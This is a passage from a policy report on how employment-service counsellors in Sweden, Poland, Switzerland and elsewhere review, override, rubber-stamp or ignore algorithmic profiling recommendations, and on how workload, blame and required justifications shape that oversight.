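The weak point is extending the line, because its shape beyond the data is an assumption. The extension is short, since counsellors across the whole sample left between 71% and 97% of their clients to search alone. Rambjer also tried assuming the best and then the worst about every unseen outcome. This needs no line, but the resulting range was too wide to distinguish the counsellors' performance from the tool's.

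Counsellors overrode 13.5% of recommendations. To judge how well they targeted need, Rambjer compared each counsellor with the tool when both left the same share of people to search alone, and measured how many of those people found full-time work within six months. Someone good at identifying people who can manage alone will have a higher rate. Only 20% of counsellors beat the tool, and on average the employment rate among the people counsellors left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower.

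The service had already weakened the tool before counsellors used it. It used cut-offs that changed with the length of unemployment instead of applying the raw score directly, which lowered the tool's performance by about one percentage point on the same measure. Fewer than 5% of counsellors would have beaten the raw score.

The paper contradicts itself on whether counsellors did better than random assignment. According to the text, they did 0.5 points worse, but according to the table, they did 0.5 points better, and 71% of counsellors beat random assignment. The table is probably right, because the tool did 1.8 points better than random assignment and the counsellors did 1.3 points worse than the tool.

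Poor targeting of need would matter less if the overrides had raised employment overall, so Rambjer also compared the clients of frequent and rare overriders. Going from no overrides to the average rate was associated with a fall of about 1.4 percentage points in full-time employment within six months. At twelve months, the estimated fall was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but this estimate used data for fewer than half of the decisions. Total earnings were about 3% lower at both six and twelve months, although the twelve-month figure was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

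Some short-term fall is expected, because people on a course tend to search less until it ends. However, Rambjer attributes most of the fall to which people the counsellors sent to programmes, and a smaller part to how many they sent. The six-month result also hardly changed when people still on a programme at that point were excluded. These data would still not show benefits that training produces after two years.

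It would be useful to know what the successful fifth of counsellors did differently. They had no more experience than their colleagues and overrode slightly less often (12.2% against 13.9%). Their clients also found work more often overall, but that is partly because Rambjer sorted the counsellors by how many of their clients found work.

The results describe counsellors with restricted discretion. They needed a committee's approval to move anyone into job-search assistance against the recommendation, and no such move appears in the data. The service also strongly advised them against overriding a recommendation for that assistance. The sample leaves out people under 25 and those who registered at local offices, who generally had weaker prospects. In April 2023 the service introduced a more accurate tool and let counsellors override it freely, but the study doesn't cover how they have done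 so.

### What counsellors know that the score lacks

When Swedish counsellors overrode a recommendation for job-search assistance, they had to record a reason, so we can see which kinds of private information were useful. For people whom counsellors left to search alone, the table compares employment after six months with 55.6%, the estimated average for the whole sample without a programme.

| Stated reason | Decisions | Full-time employment within six months, against the average |
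|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will soon start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| High job prospects, in the counsellor's judgement | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Already has help from a transition organisation, which employers and unions run | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declines the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

The largest gain came from facts like Marta's job offer, which took little judgement to use. Anyone due to start work within 90 days was normally ineligible for a programme, so the counsellor mainly had to ask whether the person had a job starting by then. A service could put that question on the registration form and let the answer change the recommendation automatically. Sweden already had a partial version of this, in which counsellors could correct the inputs and run the tool again. 5% of the first runs during a meeting produced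 a different recommendation.

Eligibility rules also explain two of the negative figures. Board members and people with help from a transition organisation did not normally qualify for a programme. They found work less often than average, but this doesn't mean the counsellors made bad decisions.

The figure for high job prospects is the best test of counsellors' judgement, and it suggests that they could recognise some people who would manage without help. The test is rough because most people recommended for job-search assistance had been unemployed for at least 180 days, which makes the average for the whole sample an imperfect comparison. Another analysis in the same paper counts only 69 overrides for high job prospects, by 47 counsellors, and it is unclear how that fits with the 502 in the table.

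Counsellors in Flanders also seem to have known valuable things about people's job prospects that the risk score did not capture. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, compared selection by algorithm with selection by counsellors and by jobseekers themselves. Their data run from 2020 to 2023, according to the replication package. However, the service used the algorithm to assign only a small fraction of the sample.

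The Flemish and Swedish results are compatible, though they may look opposed. The Flemish finding concerns what counsellors know, whereas the Swedish study measured what happened after they acted. Good information may do little to improve average outcomes if counsellors also override recommendations for weaker reasons. Across all 6,607 Swedish decisions to let someone search alone against the recommendation, employment was about the same as the sample average, even though some of the stated reasons were clearly informative.

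German counsellors made their own forecasts without seeing a score, so their forecasts can be compared directly with a model's. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compares three forecasts, obtained in late 2012 and early 2013, of whether each of 1,158 newly unemployed people would find a job within six months. The forecasts came from the jobseeker, the counsellor and a random forest, a machine learning model that combines many decision trees. The model was right 64.7% of the time, the jobseekers 63.0% and the counsellors 59.7%. The sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of these differences. Forecasting a job for everybody would have been right just over 53% of the time.

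The counsellors still had some information that the model lacked. The model alone explained 8.4% of the variation in who found work. Adding the counsellor's forecast raised this to 10.2%, adding the jobseeker's instead raised it to 13.0%, and adding both raised it to 14.0%. But when van den Berg and colleagues combined the three forecasts into a yes-or-no rule, the counsellor's forecast never changed the answer. The rule predicted a job only when both the model and the jobseeker did.

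That rule was right 66.2% of the time, 1.5 points better than the model alone. In the error condition, $e \cdot s$ exceeded $(1-e) \cdot f$ by 0.015, about a tenth of the gain in the worked example with the weaker tool. Even this may be an overestimate, because the researchers fitted and tested the rule on the same people. The small gain supports the suspicion that most wrong forecasts of unemployment could not be corrected by any reviewer, at least not by one who only makes a yes-or-no judgement.

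The German results also suggest that a counsellor may not be the best channel for private information. Jobseekers were badly over-optimistic, with 48% certain they would find a job, yet their answers added more to the model than the counsellors' forecasts did. Van den Berg and colleagues recommend routinely collecting such answers and feeding them into the model, but say that nobody from the employment service should ask the question, because jobseekers may give the answer they think the service wants to hear. Their own survey promised confidentiality. A jobseeker might well be less candid with a counsellor whose decision can affect their benefits.

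### Aims that the score leaves out

A service may care about both need and benefit, and *Prediction versus discretion* combines the two in one formula. Let $y^0$ be a jobseeker's chance of finding work without a programme, $\gamma$ the amount by which a programme would raise that chance, and $\alpha$ the weight, between 0 and 1, that the service gives to need. The value of giving this person a place is then

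$$\alpha(1-y^0) + (1-\alpha)\gamma$$

Ranking people by risk alone is best at every possible budget only if the benefit of a programme falls steadily as people's prospects without it improve. A similar condition holds almost automatically in bail decisions, because detention prevents the most misconduct among the people most likely to commit it. In job centres, even if high-risk jobseekers gain more on average, many of them may not.

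In the earlier example, one invented jobseeker has a 70% risk that a course would lower by 2 points, and the other has a 40% risk that it would lower by 15. The formula ranks the first person higher if $\alpha$ is above about 0.30 and the second higher if it is below. If a service never states a weight, each counsellor has to choose one. Sweden's government had asked counsellors to prioritise people at high risk and also to match people to jobs better, and the 892 counsellors had to balance the two.

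Rambjer suspects that many of the counsellors were trying to raise employment by giving places to people who would benefit, and misjudged who those people were. This would explain why they did worse than the tool on need even though their stated reasons suggested some skill at forecasting. This is an interpretation, because there are no data on what the counsellors were aiming for.

Lechner and Smith met the same uncertainty in a much older study, *What is the Value Added by Caseworkers?*. They examined how Swiss counsellors allocated people to programmes in 1998 and concluded that the counsellors did a poor job of maximising employment. They offered three possible explanations: the counsellors lacked the skill or knowledge, they had another goal, such as giving the most expensive help to the worst-off, or federal quotas for programme places distorted their choices. A service can address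 the first with training or a better model, but it would have to settle its own priorities to address the others. Ernst lists a follow-up to the Flemish work, "Risk or Responsiveness?", as still in progress.

A risk score can also fail to provide fair access to help. The Swedish tool recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. After adjusting for the groups' different job prospects, Rambjer still found a gap of about 7 percentage points, and describes it as a bias against natives because they were missing out on help. Counsellors sent 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives to programmes, narrowing the unadjusted gap mostly by adding natives.

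Although access became more equal, natives who met a counsellor who often made overrides were less likely to be in full-time work after six months. The study found no clear effect on immigrants, but that estimate was much less precise. The counsellors made the system fairer if the service regards a programme place as a benefit in itself, but if it regards a place as a means to a job, the extra places they gave natives didn't help in the short run.

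The counsellors did not promote equal access in general either. The tool recommended programmes for 9.7% of women and 8.4% of men, but the counsellors sent 12.3% of women and 14.3% of men, which Rambjer counts as a new bias against women. A service that objects to a gap between groups would do better to examine the model and its cut-offs, where it can make one deliberate change and check the result, than to rely on hundreds of separate decisions to correct the gap.

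### Answering to the jobseeker

The people who declined a programme had the worst results in the Swedish table, with only about 24% in full-time work within six months. The 195 overrides that let them search alone look terrible as forecasts, but the counsellors were presumably responding to an objection rather than predicting that these people would do well.

Swedish rules required counsellors to let jobseekers state their disagreement and give reasons, and to consider whether those reasons changed the assessment. The counsellor could still insist. If the jobseeker kept refusing, the case went to the monitoring unit, which decided whether to impose a sanction. Because of the selective labels problem, nobody knows whether more of the 195 would have found work if their counsellors had insisted.

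An inspector who wants to know whether counsellors answer properly to jobseekers should therefore check whether the counsellor explained the recommendation, heard the objection and recorded a reason for accepting or rejecting it, rather than look at employment rates. The poor results still show that refusal is a warning sign. The service reassessed independent searchers every six months, but could have contacted this group much sooner without overruling anyone.

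Another weakness of the Swedish arrangement for this task was that jobseekers had no personal counsellor. They met whoever took the slot they booked, so someone who had objected in March might have to explain everything again to a different counsellor in September. The near-random allocation that made Rambjer's study possible also meant that no counsellor was answerable to a jobseeker for long. A service that wants its reviewers to do this task needs to give each jobseeker a named contact, or at least keep a record of the objection and the reply that the next counsellor will read before the meeting.

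## Preventing rubber-stamping and neglect of the system's advice

A service may gain little from having a named counsellor review the system's advice, even if that counsellor listens to jobseekers. The counsellor may rubber-stamp the advice, or neglect it by deciding just as they would have without it. Polish counsellors mostly rubber-stamped the advice between 2014 and 2019, and Swiss counsellors neglected it in a 2005 trial, although formal rules in both countries left the decision to the counsellor.

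### The Polish questionnaire

From 2014, Polish job centres had to assign every registered jobseeker to one of three profiles. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes the process. The software used existing records to answer eight of 24 questions, on matters such as age, education and length of unemployment, and the counsellor entered the other 16 answers during an interview. Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, with more points for poorer prospects. The software added the points into two totals, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for readiness to work, multiplied the totals by fixed coefficients, and compared the results with cut-offs to recommend a profile.

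Profile II gave access to the widest range of support. People in profile I were supposed to manage mostly by themselves, though they could apply for some help, such as a subsidy to start a business. People in profile III could use only special programmes, which few offices ran. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of jobseekers were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Nobody could appeal against their profile.

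The ministry's internal documents show that the developers tuned the formula to split jobseekers 20–60–20, and that the ministry later changed the split to 15–70–15. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska found in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that no statistical analysis linked the profiles to jobseekers' needs. A recommended profile was therefore weak evidence of what any individual needed, and an attentive counsellor should have found many profiles to correct.

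The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its list of answers because it feared that jobseekers would give false answers to qualify for more help. Counsellors asked the multiple-choice questions as if they were open ones. If a Polish counsellor had asked Marta what she was ready to do to improve her chances, she might have said that she would look harder for vacancies. The hidden list also included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, working abroad and working without a contract. The ministry's handbook treated every answer except "I'm not ready to do anything" as a good sign, so she could have lost out by failing to guess what was on the list. Jobseekers were best placed to notice a wrong answer, but they could not see which boxes the counsellor ticked. One man learned that the profiles existed only when researchers interviewed him.

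Counsellors could accept the recommended profile without giving a reason, but to change it they had to type a justification. A green warning reminded them that the system registered every change, and the ministry could inspect these records. The handbook said counsellors could change a profile when a jobseeker's attitude did not seem to match their answers, which presented the override partly as a defence against cheating.

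Job-centre staff changed 0.58% of profiles, often quoted as 0.6%. This figure comes from a letter that the ministry sent to job-centre directors in 2015, so it can cover only the early part of the scheme. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska do not give the exact period, and they later put corrections at below 4%. Both figures are very low, but the lower one should not be quoted for all five years.

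The letter also reported that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, which is consistent with a change rate of 0.58%. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, on average, so a counsellor who profiled each of them once and changed 0.58% of the results would have made one or two changes.

### Why Polish counsellors rarely objected

In an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff called the profiling system useless for their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Using interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022) found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. The paper attributes this reluctance to policy and to the way offices worked, including electronic surveillance, management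 and working conditions.

According to ministry statistics, the average profiling interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Counsellors often held them in shared rooms with no privacy, where a jobseeker might well not mention an illness or a criminal record. Counsellors therefore had little chance of learning anything that would justify an override, and writing the justification would have taken much of the time available for the next person.

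A simple model shows how such costs affect a counsellor's choice. Let $p$ be the probability, in the counsellor's judgement, that the recommendation is wrong. Let $b$ be the value that the counsellor places on getting the category right, and $h$ the extra trouble of overriding compared with agreeing. If there are only two categories, overriding is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h}{2b}$$

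If overriding is no more trouble than agreeing, the counsellor will override whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If the extra trouble equals 40% of the benefit of correcting an error, the counsellor will override only when at least 70% sure. If it equals the full benefit, the counsellor will not override even when certain the recommendation is wrong.

In Poland $h$ was high and $b$ was often low. Programmes were scarce. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in one, so moving somebody from profile III to profile II would often have changed little. Some counsellors also welcomed the third profile. One told the researchers that it was "a big plus", because those people needed only an occasional short visit, which left more time for others. The way the ministry measured offices' performance added further pressures, which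 are part of the incentives that reviewers face.

### Changing the answers instead of the result

Counsellors had an easier way to influence the profile, because they chose the answers the software used to calculate it. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 answers, but they didn't include homelessness or a criminal record. Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska how they dealt with homeless jobseekers. Some ticked whatever seemed closest, such as "too much competition" for someone employers would reject for having no address. Some asked more questions until they found a listed problem that also applied. Others made sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

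In the first two cases, counsellors were trying to fit a real situation into a poorly designed form. In the third, they had already decided on the result. GISWatch reports that some staff also adjusted profiles to meet jobseekers' expectations, so staff influence did not always work against the jobseeker. The 2022 study likewise found that counsellors worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

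Nobody seems to have measured how often counsellors in Poland steered the answers, so the extent of human influence there is unknown. Counting overrides doesn't reveal steering, because a counsellor who steers the answers and then accepts the result is recorded as agreeing with it. Steering is also worse for the jobseeker than an open override, because it leaves no reason for anyone to examine later. A service can make steering less tempting by adding an "other" box to the form and making it easier to disagree honestly. It can also show jobseekers the answers before the software calculates a result.

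### How the scheme ended

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, campaigned against the system, and in 2016 an administrative court ruled that the secret scoring rules were public information. Panoptykon also persuaded Poland's human rights commissioner to take the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal. The commissioner's application relied on the constitutional rights to privacy and to the protection of personal data (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2016).

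In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal unanimously found the profiling provisions unconstitutional because the minister had specified by regulation which personal data the service could use for profiling, when Parliament should have done so by statute. The tribunal discontinued the rest of the case, and the government stopped using the system in 2019. The judges did not have to consider whether five minutes with a counsellor amounted to real human review, so the case is a poor precedent for anyone who wants to challenge rubber-stamping. Parliament could have fixed the problem by putting the list of permitted data in the statute, without giving counsellors any more time or freedom.

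### Switzerland, 2005

Counsellors were entirely free to ignore the Swiss tool. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a randomised trial that ran in 21 employment offices from May or June to December 2005. Within each office, the researchers randomly gave about half the regular counsellors access to a website with predictions for their own clients. In total, 146 counsellors had access and 137 did not. The researchers had first removed those who said they did not want to take part, so the remaining counsellors were probably more open to the tool than their colleagues.

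The tool was a targeting model that estimated how many months of stable work each jobseeker aged 25 to 55 would have in the next year with each type of programme, starting now, or with none. For one sample client, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 after computer training and 2.7 after a job-search course. The website marked the best options in green and the worst in red. Several options could be green if their estimates were not statistically different, and the researchers advised counsellors to choose a green option. New predictions appeared every two weeks.

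The website's visit records show that counsellors used it little. For 63% of the jobseekers whose counsellors had access, nobody opened the predictions. Twenty-one of the counsellors never looked at any, and interest declined over the months. These figures exclude Geneva, where the two participating offices ignored the tool almost completely.

Access to the predictions did not change the choice of programme. In the group with access, 29% of jobseekers got one of their best-rated options within 90 days, and 12% got the option with the highest prediction. The shares were the same in the comparison group, whose predictions the researchers calculated but showed to no one. "No programme" could be one of the best-rated options, so some jobseekers matched simply because a counsellor had assigned them nothing. Without the comparison group, a manager might have concluded that counsellors followed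 the tool more than a quarter of the time, when all the matches could have been coincidence.

The predictions might still have influenced the minority of cases in which counsellors opened them. A direct comparison of opened and unopened cases would be misleading, because counsellors looked more often when a client had been unemployed repeatedly. Behncke and colleagues instead used the random allocation. If an unopened prediction has no effect, any difference between the two groups must come from the 37% of cases in which somebody looked, so the effect of looking is roughly

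$$\frac{0.29-0.29}{0.37}=0$$

The full analysis, which accounted for jobseekers' characteristics, also found no sign that looking at the advice made counsellors more likely to follow it. The only clear result in any region for these 90-day choices was negative, among newly registered jobseekers in Basel.

The counsellors' choices differed clearly from the tool's recommendations, so prior agreement does not explain why they ignored it. The researchers suggest that counsellors trusted their own experience more, or saw the tool as a threat to their independence. Such fears, including staff concerns about losing their jobs, had already stopped a similar Canadian system before anyone tried it in the field.

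Counsellors may also have neglected the advice because their aims differed from the tool's. In a separate survey, about 40% of Swiss counsellors said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve their personal situation, and only 25% chose a rapid return to work, which the law put first. A counsellor who used a course to restore someone's confidence would have had little use for a forecast of months in work. The tool's broad programme classes may also have made the advice less useful.

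The trial can't show whether neglecting the advice did any harm, because it had no group of counsellors who followed the advice. The researchers therefore recommend incentives in future trials.

### Accepting and ignoring by default

Counsellors in both countries may have done whatever took least effort. If a Polish counsellor did nothing after the interview, the recommended profile took effect, whereas if a Swiss counsellor did nothing, the website stayed closed and the decision went ahead as usual. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the two schemes also differed in period, purpose and quality, and no study has compared the two defaults within one service.

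Article 14 of the AI Act does more to prevent rubber-stamping than neglect. Both the Polish and Swiss systems let counsellors override the output, as paragraph 4(d) requires, so an inspector who checked only for that power could have passed either. The Polish scheme would have had much more trouble meeting the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system. The Swiss counsellors were using their right to disregard the output, so the Act does not protect a service from buying advice that its staff will ignore. Such neglect wastes the money spent on a tool, and perhaps the help it could have given, but the errors of a system that nobody follows do little direct harm.

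### How much automation bias explains

Automation bias, which Article 14 names, might explain the Polish override rate, but it cannot explain the Swiss result. Experiments on public decisions also give it less support than its place in the Act might suggest. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result.

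The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, the researchers' term for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Participants did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias and also found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

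These experiments compared one adviser with another, so they do not show that people use advice well. Participants could have relied too heavily on both advisers. A reviewer who overrides many recommendations can still do harm by accepting the ones that fit a prejudice and questioning the rest, and this would not appear as rubber-stamping in the statistics. The experiments also took place online, with participants who did not have 234 clients or a ministry that could read their justifications.

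Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that earlier work concentrated on the mental limits that lead people to rely too much on automated systems, and neglected the conditions in which people work. Her field research on the Polish scheme identifies four kinds of influence on oversight: policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology. A case study of one scheme can't establish how much each contributed.

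Advisers within the same service also differ. A French study summarised in *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* found that some advisers ignored the profiling tools and entered the data afterwards, some used them to check their own diagnosis, and others relied on them for most of the diagnosis. Older advisers with civil-service status were more reluctant to use the tools than younger ones. One office could therefore have both rubber-stamping and neglect while the service's average figures looked reasonable.

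A service could test the competing explanations cheaply by dropping the written justification for overrides in a random half of its offices while showing the same scores everywhere. If overrides rose sharply, having to justify them had been holding counsellors back. If the number of overrides didn't change, the service would have to look at trust in the system, lack of time or lack of useful information.

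### Time for each case

The Polish figures show that counsellors had very little time and very rarely overrode the system. No study gave some offices longer interviews and compared the results, so we don't know whether more time would have led to more overrides, or better ones. Still, five minutes seems too short to gather private information, check the inputs and explain a decision.

A designer can work out how long proper reviews will take before promising them. A counsellor with 234 clients needs about 20 hours to see each of them once for 5.2 minutes. At 20 minutes each, this takes 78 hours, or roughly two working weeks. A service without enough staff time for this could give short reviews to most people and long ones to those near a cut-off or with unusual records. Swiss counsellors did something similar unprompted when they opened the predictions more often for people with repeated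 unemployment. But the people the system gets most wrong may look ordinary in its data, so some of the long reviews should go to people chosen at random.

An inspector can ask for the distribution of review times as well as the average. If most reviews took less time than it takes to read the screen, the counsellors cannot have assessed those cases. A long review is much weaker evidence that a counsellor did assess the case, since they may have left the page open while doing something else. For the same reason, a minimum review time enforced by the software would probably achieve little.

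### Reasons and approval

Polish counsellors had to justify their decisions only when they disagreed with the system, and researchers name this as one cause of their reluctance to disagree. The evidence comes from interviews and documents, not an experiment. In Sweden, some overrides needed a committee's approval, and none of these appear in the data, which also suggests that procedural obstacles can stop people from objecting altogether.

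Overrides should not necessarily be as easy as possible. In the model above, making them harder first removes the ones counsellors are least sure about. If counsellors judge their own certainty well, the remaining overrides will be right more often. The Swedish study of 2022 found that overrides did not improve results on average, so a service might reasonably want fewer of them. But having to fill in a form also deters counsellors who are busy or afraid of their manager, however sure they are.

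Written reasons are useful too, as the Swedish records of job offers and refused programmes showed. The service can keep them and reduce the imbalance by also asking for a reason when counsellors agree. None of the job-centre studies described here tested this. It might make counsellors think before accepting the advice, or they might paste in the same sentence every time. If a reason takes three minutes to write, explaining every agreement would take a counsellor with 234 clients almost 12 hours, while explaining a random tenth would take a little over an hour. If the software asks for the reason only after the counsellor has decided, counsellors can't know in advance which agreements they will have to explain.

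The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance is that operators should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions, according to Fox Rothschild's summary in *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025). The green warning in the Polish software had nearly the opposite effect. To learn from overrides, a service still has to record them, but it can tell counsellors who will read the records and why, and it can record agreements in the same way.

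Requiring a manager to approve overrides in advance is harder to justify when the counsellor's advantage is private information, because the manager has usually not met the jobseeker. An override that gives someone more help could take effect at once, with a manager checking a sample later. Prior approval makes more sense when an override would take help away, as when some Polish counsellors steered homeless people into profile III. No study has tested this suggestion, and it works only if people cannot get the same result by altering the inputs.

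### Training

Swiss counsellors received a one-hour introduction to the website, and the researchers thought the introduction unlikely to change how anyone worked. In the trial, an hour of instruction plus free access was not enough. Everyone with access got the same introduction, so the trial cannot show whether a longer course would have helped.

The content of training matters as well as its length. Polish training materials warned counsellors about jobseekers who might cheat, which taught them to doubt the jobseeker more than the formula. According to the French study, new advisers received nine days of training that focused on mastering the IT systems. Advisers can learn to use a system without learning when its recommendations are likely to be wrong.

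Practice on old cases is a more promising method, although these studies did not try it. Counsellors would see past records with the system's recommendation, decide whether to follow it, and then learn what happened to the person. In an afternoon, they would get feedback that normally takes a year or more. The trainer would have to choose cases carefully because of the selective labels problem.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the score

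A service could also ask counsellors to record their own view before the software shows its recommendation. Counsellors in the German study of 2012 and 2013 made forecasts without seeing a score, which shows that this is feasible. They did not see the score afterwards either, so the study did not test whether seeing it then would have improved their final decisions.

This method would probably let the service distinguish agreement from deference. If Marta's counsellor writes "middle group", sees "bottom group" and switches without explanation, the record shows that the system changed the decision. If the counsellor had written "bottom group" from the start, accepting the recommendation would not suggest rubber-stamping. The method might also reduce neglect, because a counsellor who has just written down a different answer can hardly avoid noticing the disagreement. But people may become attached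 to what they have written and dismiss good advice, the original problem in Switzerland.

The counsellor's first judgement is independent of the score only if the counsellor has not already shaped that score. In Poland the counsellor chose the answers to 16 of the 24 questions, so when a profile matched the counsellor's view, the match partly reflected the counsellor's own answers. A service that wants an independent second opinion would have to take the inputs from records or from the jobseeker, or have a different employee enter them.

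## Setting the incentives reviewers face

A counsellor who has formed an independent opinion may still not act on it if disagreeing with the system is riskier for them than agreeing. Suppose the system puts Marta in the bottom group and her counsellor accepts this. If she then spends a year out of work when a course would have got her a job, a manager reviewing the case will find that the counsellor followed the system. If the counsellor instead moves her to the middle group and pays for a course, and she is still unemployed a year later, the manager will find a wasted course and a counsellor who overruled the system.

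### How blame changes the best choice

The model of Polish counsellors' choices included only the trouble of overriding. An example with invented numbers shows the effect of adding blame. Suppose putting someone in the wrong group does 10 points of harm, and the counsellor minds this harm as much as the service does. Overriding takes time, which adds 1 point. Managers add 1 point of blame if the counsellor made the error by following the system, and 10 points if by overriding it. The table gives the counsellor's total points, with the service's total in brackets.

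| | Recommendation is right | Recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor follows it | 0 (0) | 11 (10) |
| Counsellor overrides it | 21 (11) | 1 (1) |

Suppose Marta's counsellor thinks there is a 60% chance that the bottom group is wrong for her. The service's expected loss is 6 points if the counsellor follows the recommendation and 5 if they override it, so the counsellor should override. But the counsellor's own expected loss is 6.6 points for following and 9 for overriding. A counsellor who minimises their own loss will therefore leave Marta in the bottom group.

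With these numbers, the service would want an override whenever the counsellor is more than 55% sure that the recommendation is wrong, but the counsellor will wait until they are about 68% sure. If the counsellor got 10 points of blame for either kind of error, their threshold would fall to about 53%. The distortion therefore comes from blaming one error more than the other, and a manager who is equally strict about both does little damage.

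This counsellor follows the system despite thinking it is probably wrong. That isn't automation bias, so the awareness of it required under Article 14(4)(b) wouldn't change what they do.

### Recommendations as cover

McLaughlin and Spiess analyse the same imbalance mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), using the example of a judge who decides whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. Let $c_I$ be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved well, and $c_{II}$ the cost of releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court. A judge who minimises expected cost releases anyone whose risk of misconduct is no higher than

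$$\frac{c_I}{c_I+c_{II}}$$

Now suppose that the algorithm recommends jail, and that the judge expects extra trouble, $\Delta$, if they release the defendant and it goes badly. The highest risk they will accept drops to

$$\frac{c_I}{c_I+c_{II}+\Delta}$$

If the two costs are 1 and 4, the judge releases people with a risk of up to 20%. If $\Delta$ is 5, the limit falls to 10%. Defendants with a risk between 10% and 20% then stay in jail because the judge fears the consequences of disagreeing, even though the judge's estimate of their risk already accounts for the algorithm's advice. The information the judge gained in the courtroom has less influence on the decision, which defeats one of the main purposes of having a reviewer.

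McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the designer make the algorithm give the intimidating recommendation less often, or have it give no recommendation when it is least certain. Without a recommendation, the reviewer has nothing to overrule and so no extra blame to fear. A job centre could withhold recommendations for people close to a cut-off, such as Marta. McLaughlin and Spiess derived these results from a model and did not test them in a courtroom or an office.

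Bail decisions in Kentucky provide some evidence that recommendations matter apart from the information in them. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied decisions from 2011 to 2013. Judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new policy recommended that they not demand money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by 50%, although the calculation of risk stayed the same. If judges had used the algorithm only as a source of information, their decisions should not have changed.

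The policy also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which Albright estimates they had previously done in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants close to the cut-off. Albright suggests that judges who follow a recommendation can share any blame with whoever designed it. The data don't measure blame, though, and judges may also have read the new policy as a statement of what lawmakers wanted. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright claims only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions".

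Elections offer another way to look for the effect, because they increase scrutiny of judges while the algorithm stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) reports that just before a vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that they returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. This is consistent with judges using the recommendations as cover, but judges who simply wanted to look tough would have behaved the same way. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) adds qualitative evidence that judges use risk scores partly to manage their own legitimacy.

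### The Fribourg experiment

The 2005 Swiss trial's researchers called for stronger incentives to comply, but a later experiment in the canton of Fribourg suggests that counsellors can respond to a forecast without such incentives, and in an unintended way. Arni and Körtner (May 2026) analyse 3,183 people who registered as unemployed there between October 2013 and February 2014, and their 86 counsellors.

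The service wanted counsellors to spot people at risk of long-term unemployment early and give them more help. After the first meeting, the counsellor recorded details such as the jobseeker's motivation and the quality of their applications, and estimated how many days they would be unemployed. Software combined the details with administrative records to make its own forecast. Each counsellor then saw this forecast, with no recommended action, for a random half of their cases. According to Arni, the screen showed the forecast both in days and as one of five risk levels, next to the counsellor's own estimate, so any disagreement was obvious.

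The next table shows how seeing the forecast changed two outcomes, in percentage points, compared with similar cases in which it stayed hidden.

| Forecast length of unemployment | Second meeting within 30 days | Left unemployment for a job within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +5.9 | +6.6 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| More than 180 days | −1.5 | −0.7 |

People forecast to be unemployed for only a short time got extra meetings and found work sooner. On both outcomes, the effect for this group differed from the effect for people with middling forecasts by more than chance would readily explain. The people the service had wanted to help got nothing extra. Whatever the forecast, counsellors made no clear change to sanctions, programme places or the number of job applications they required.

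The faster exits do not seem to have led to worse jobs, since earnings and repeat unemployment over the following two years were similar. But by twelve months the advantage in finding work was no longer statistically clear. The three-month gap may also exaggerate the benefit. Each counsellor served people in both halves of the experiment, so an extra meeting for one person could have taken time from another whose forecast was hidden.

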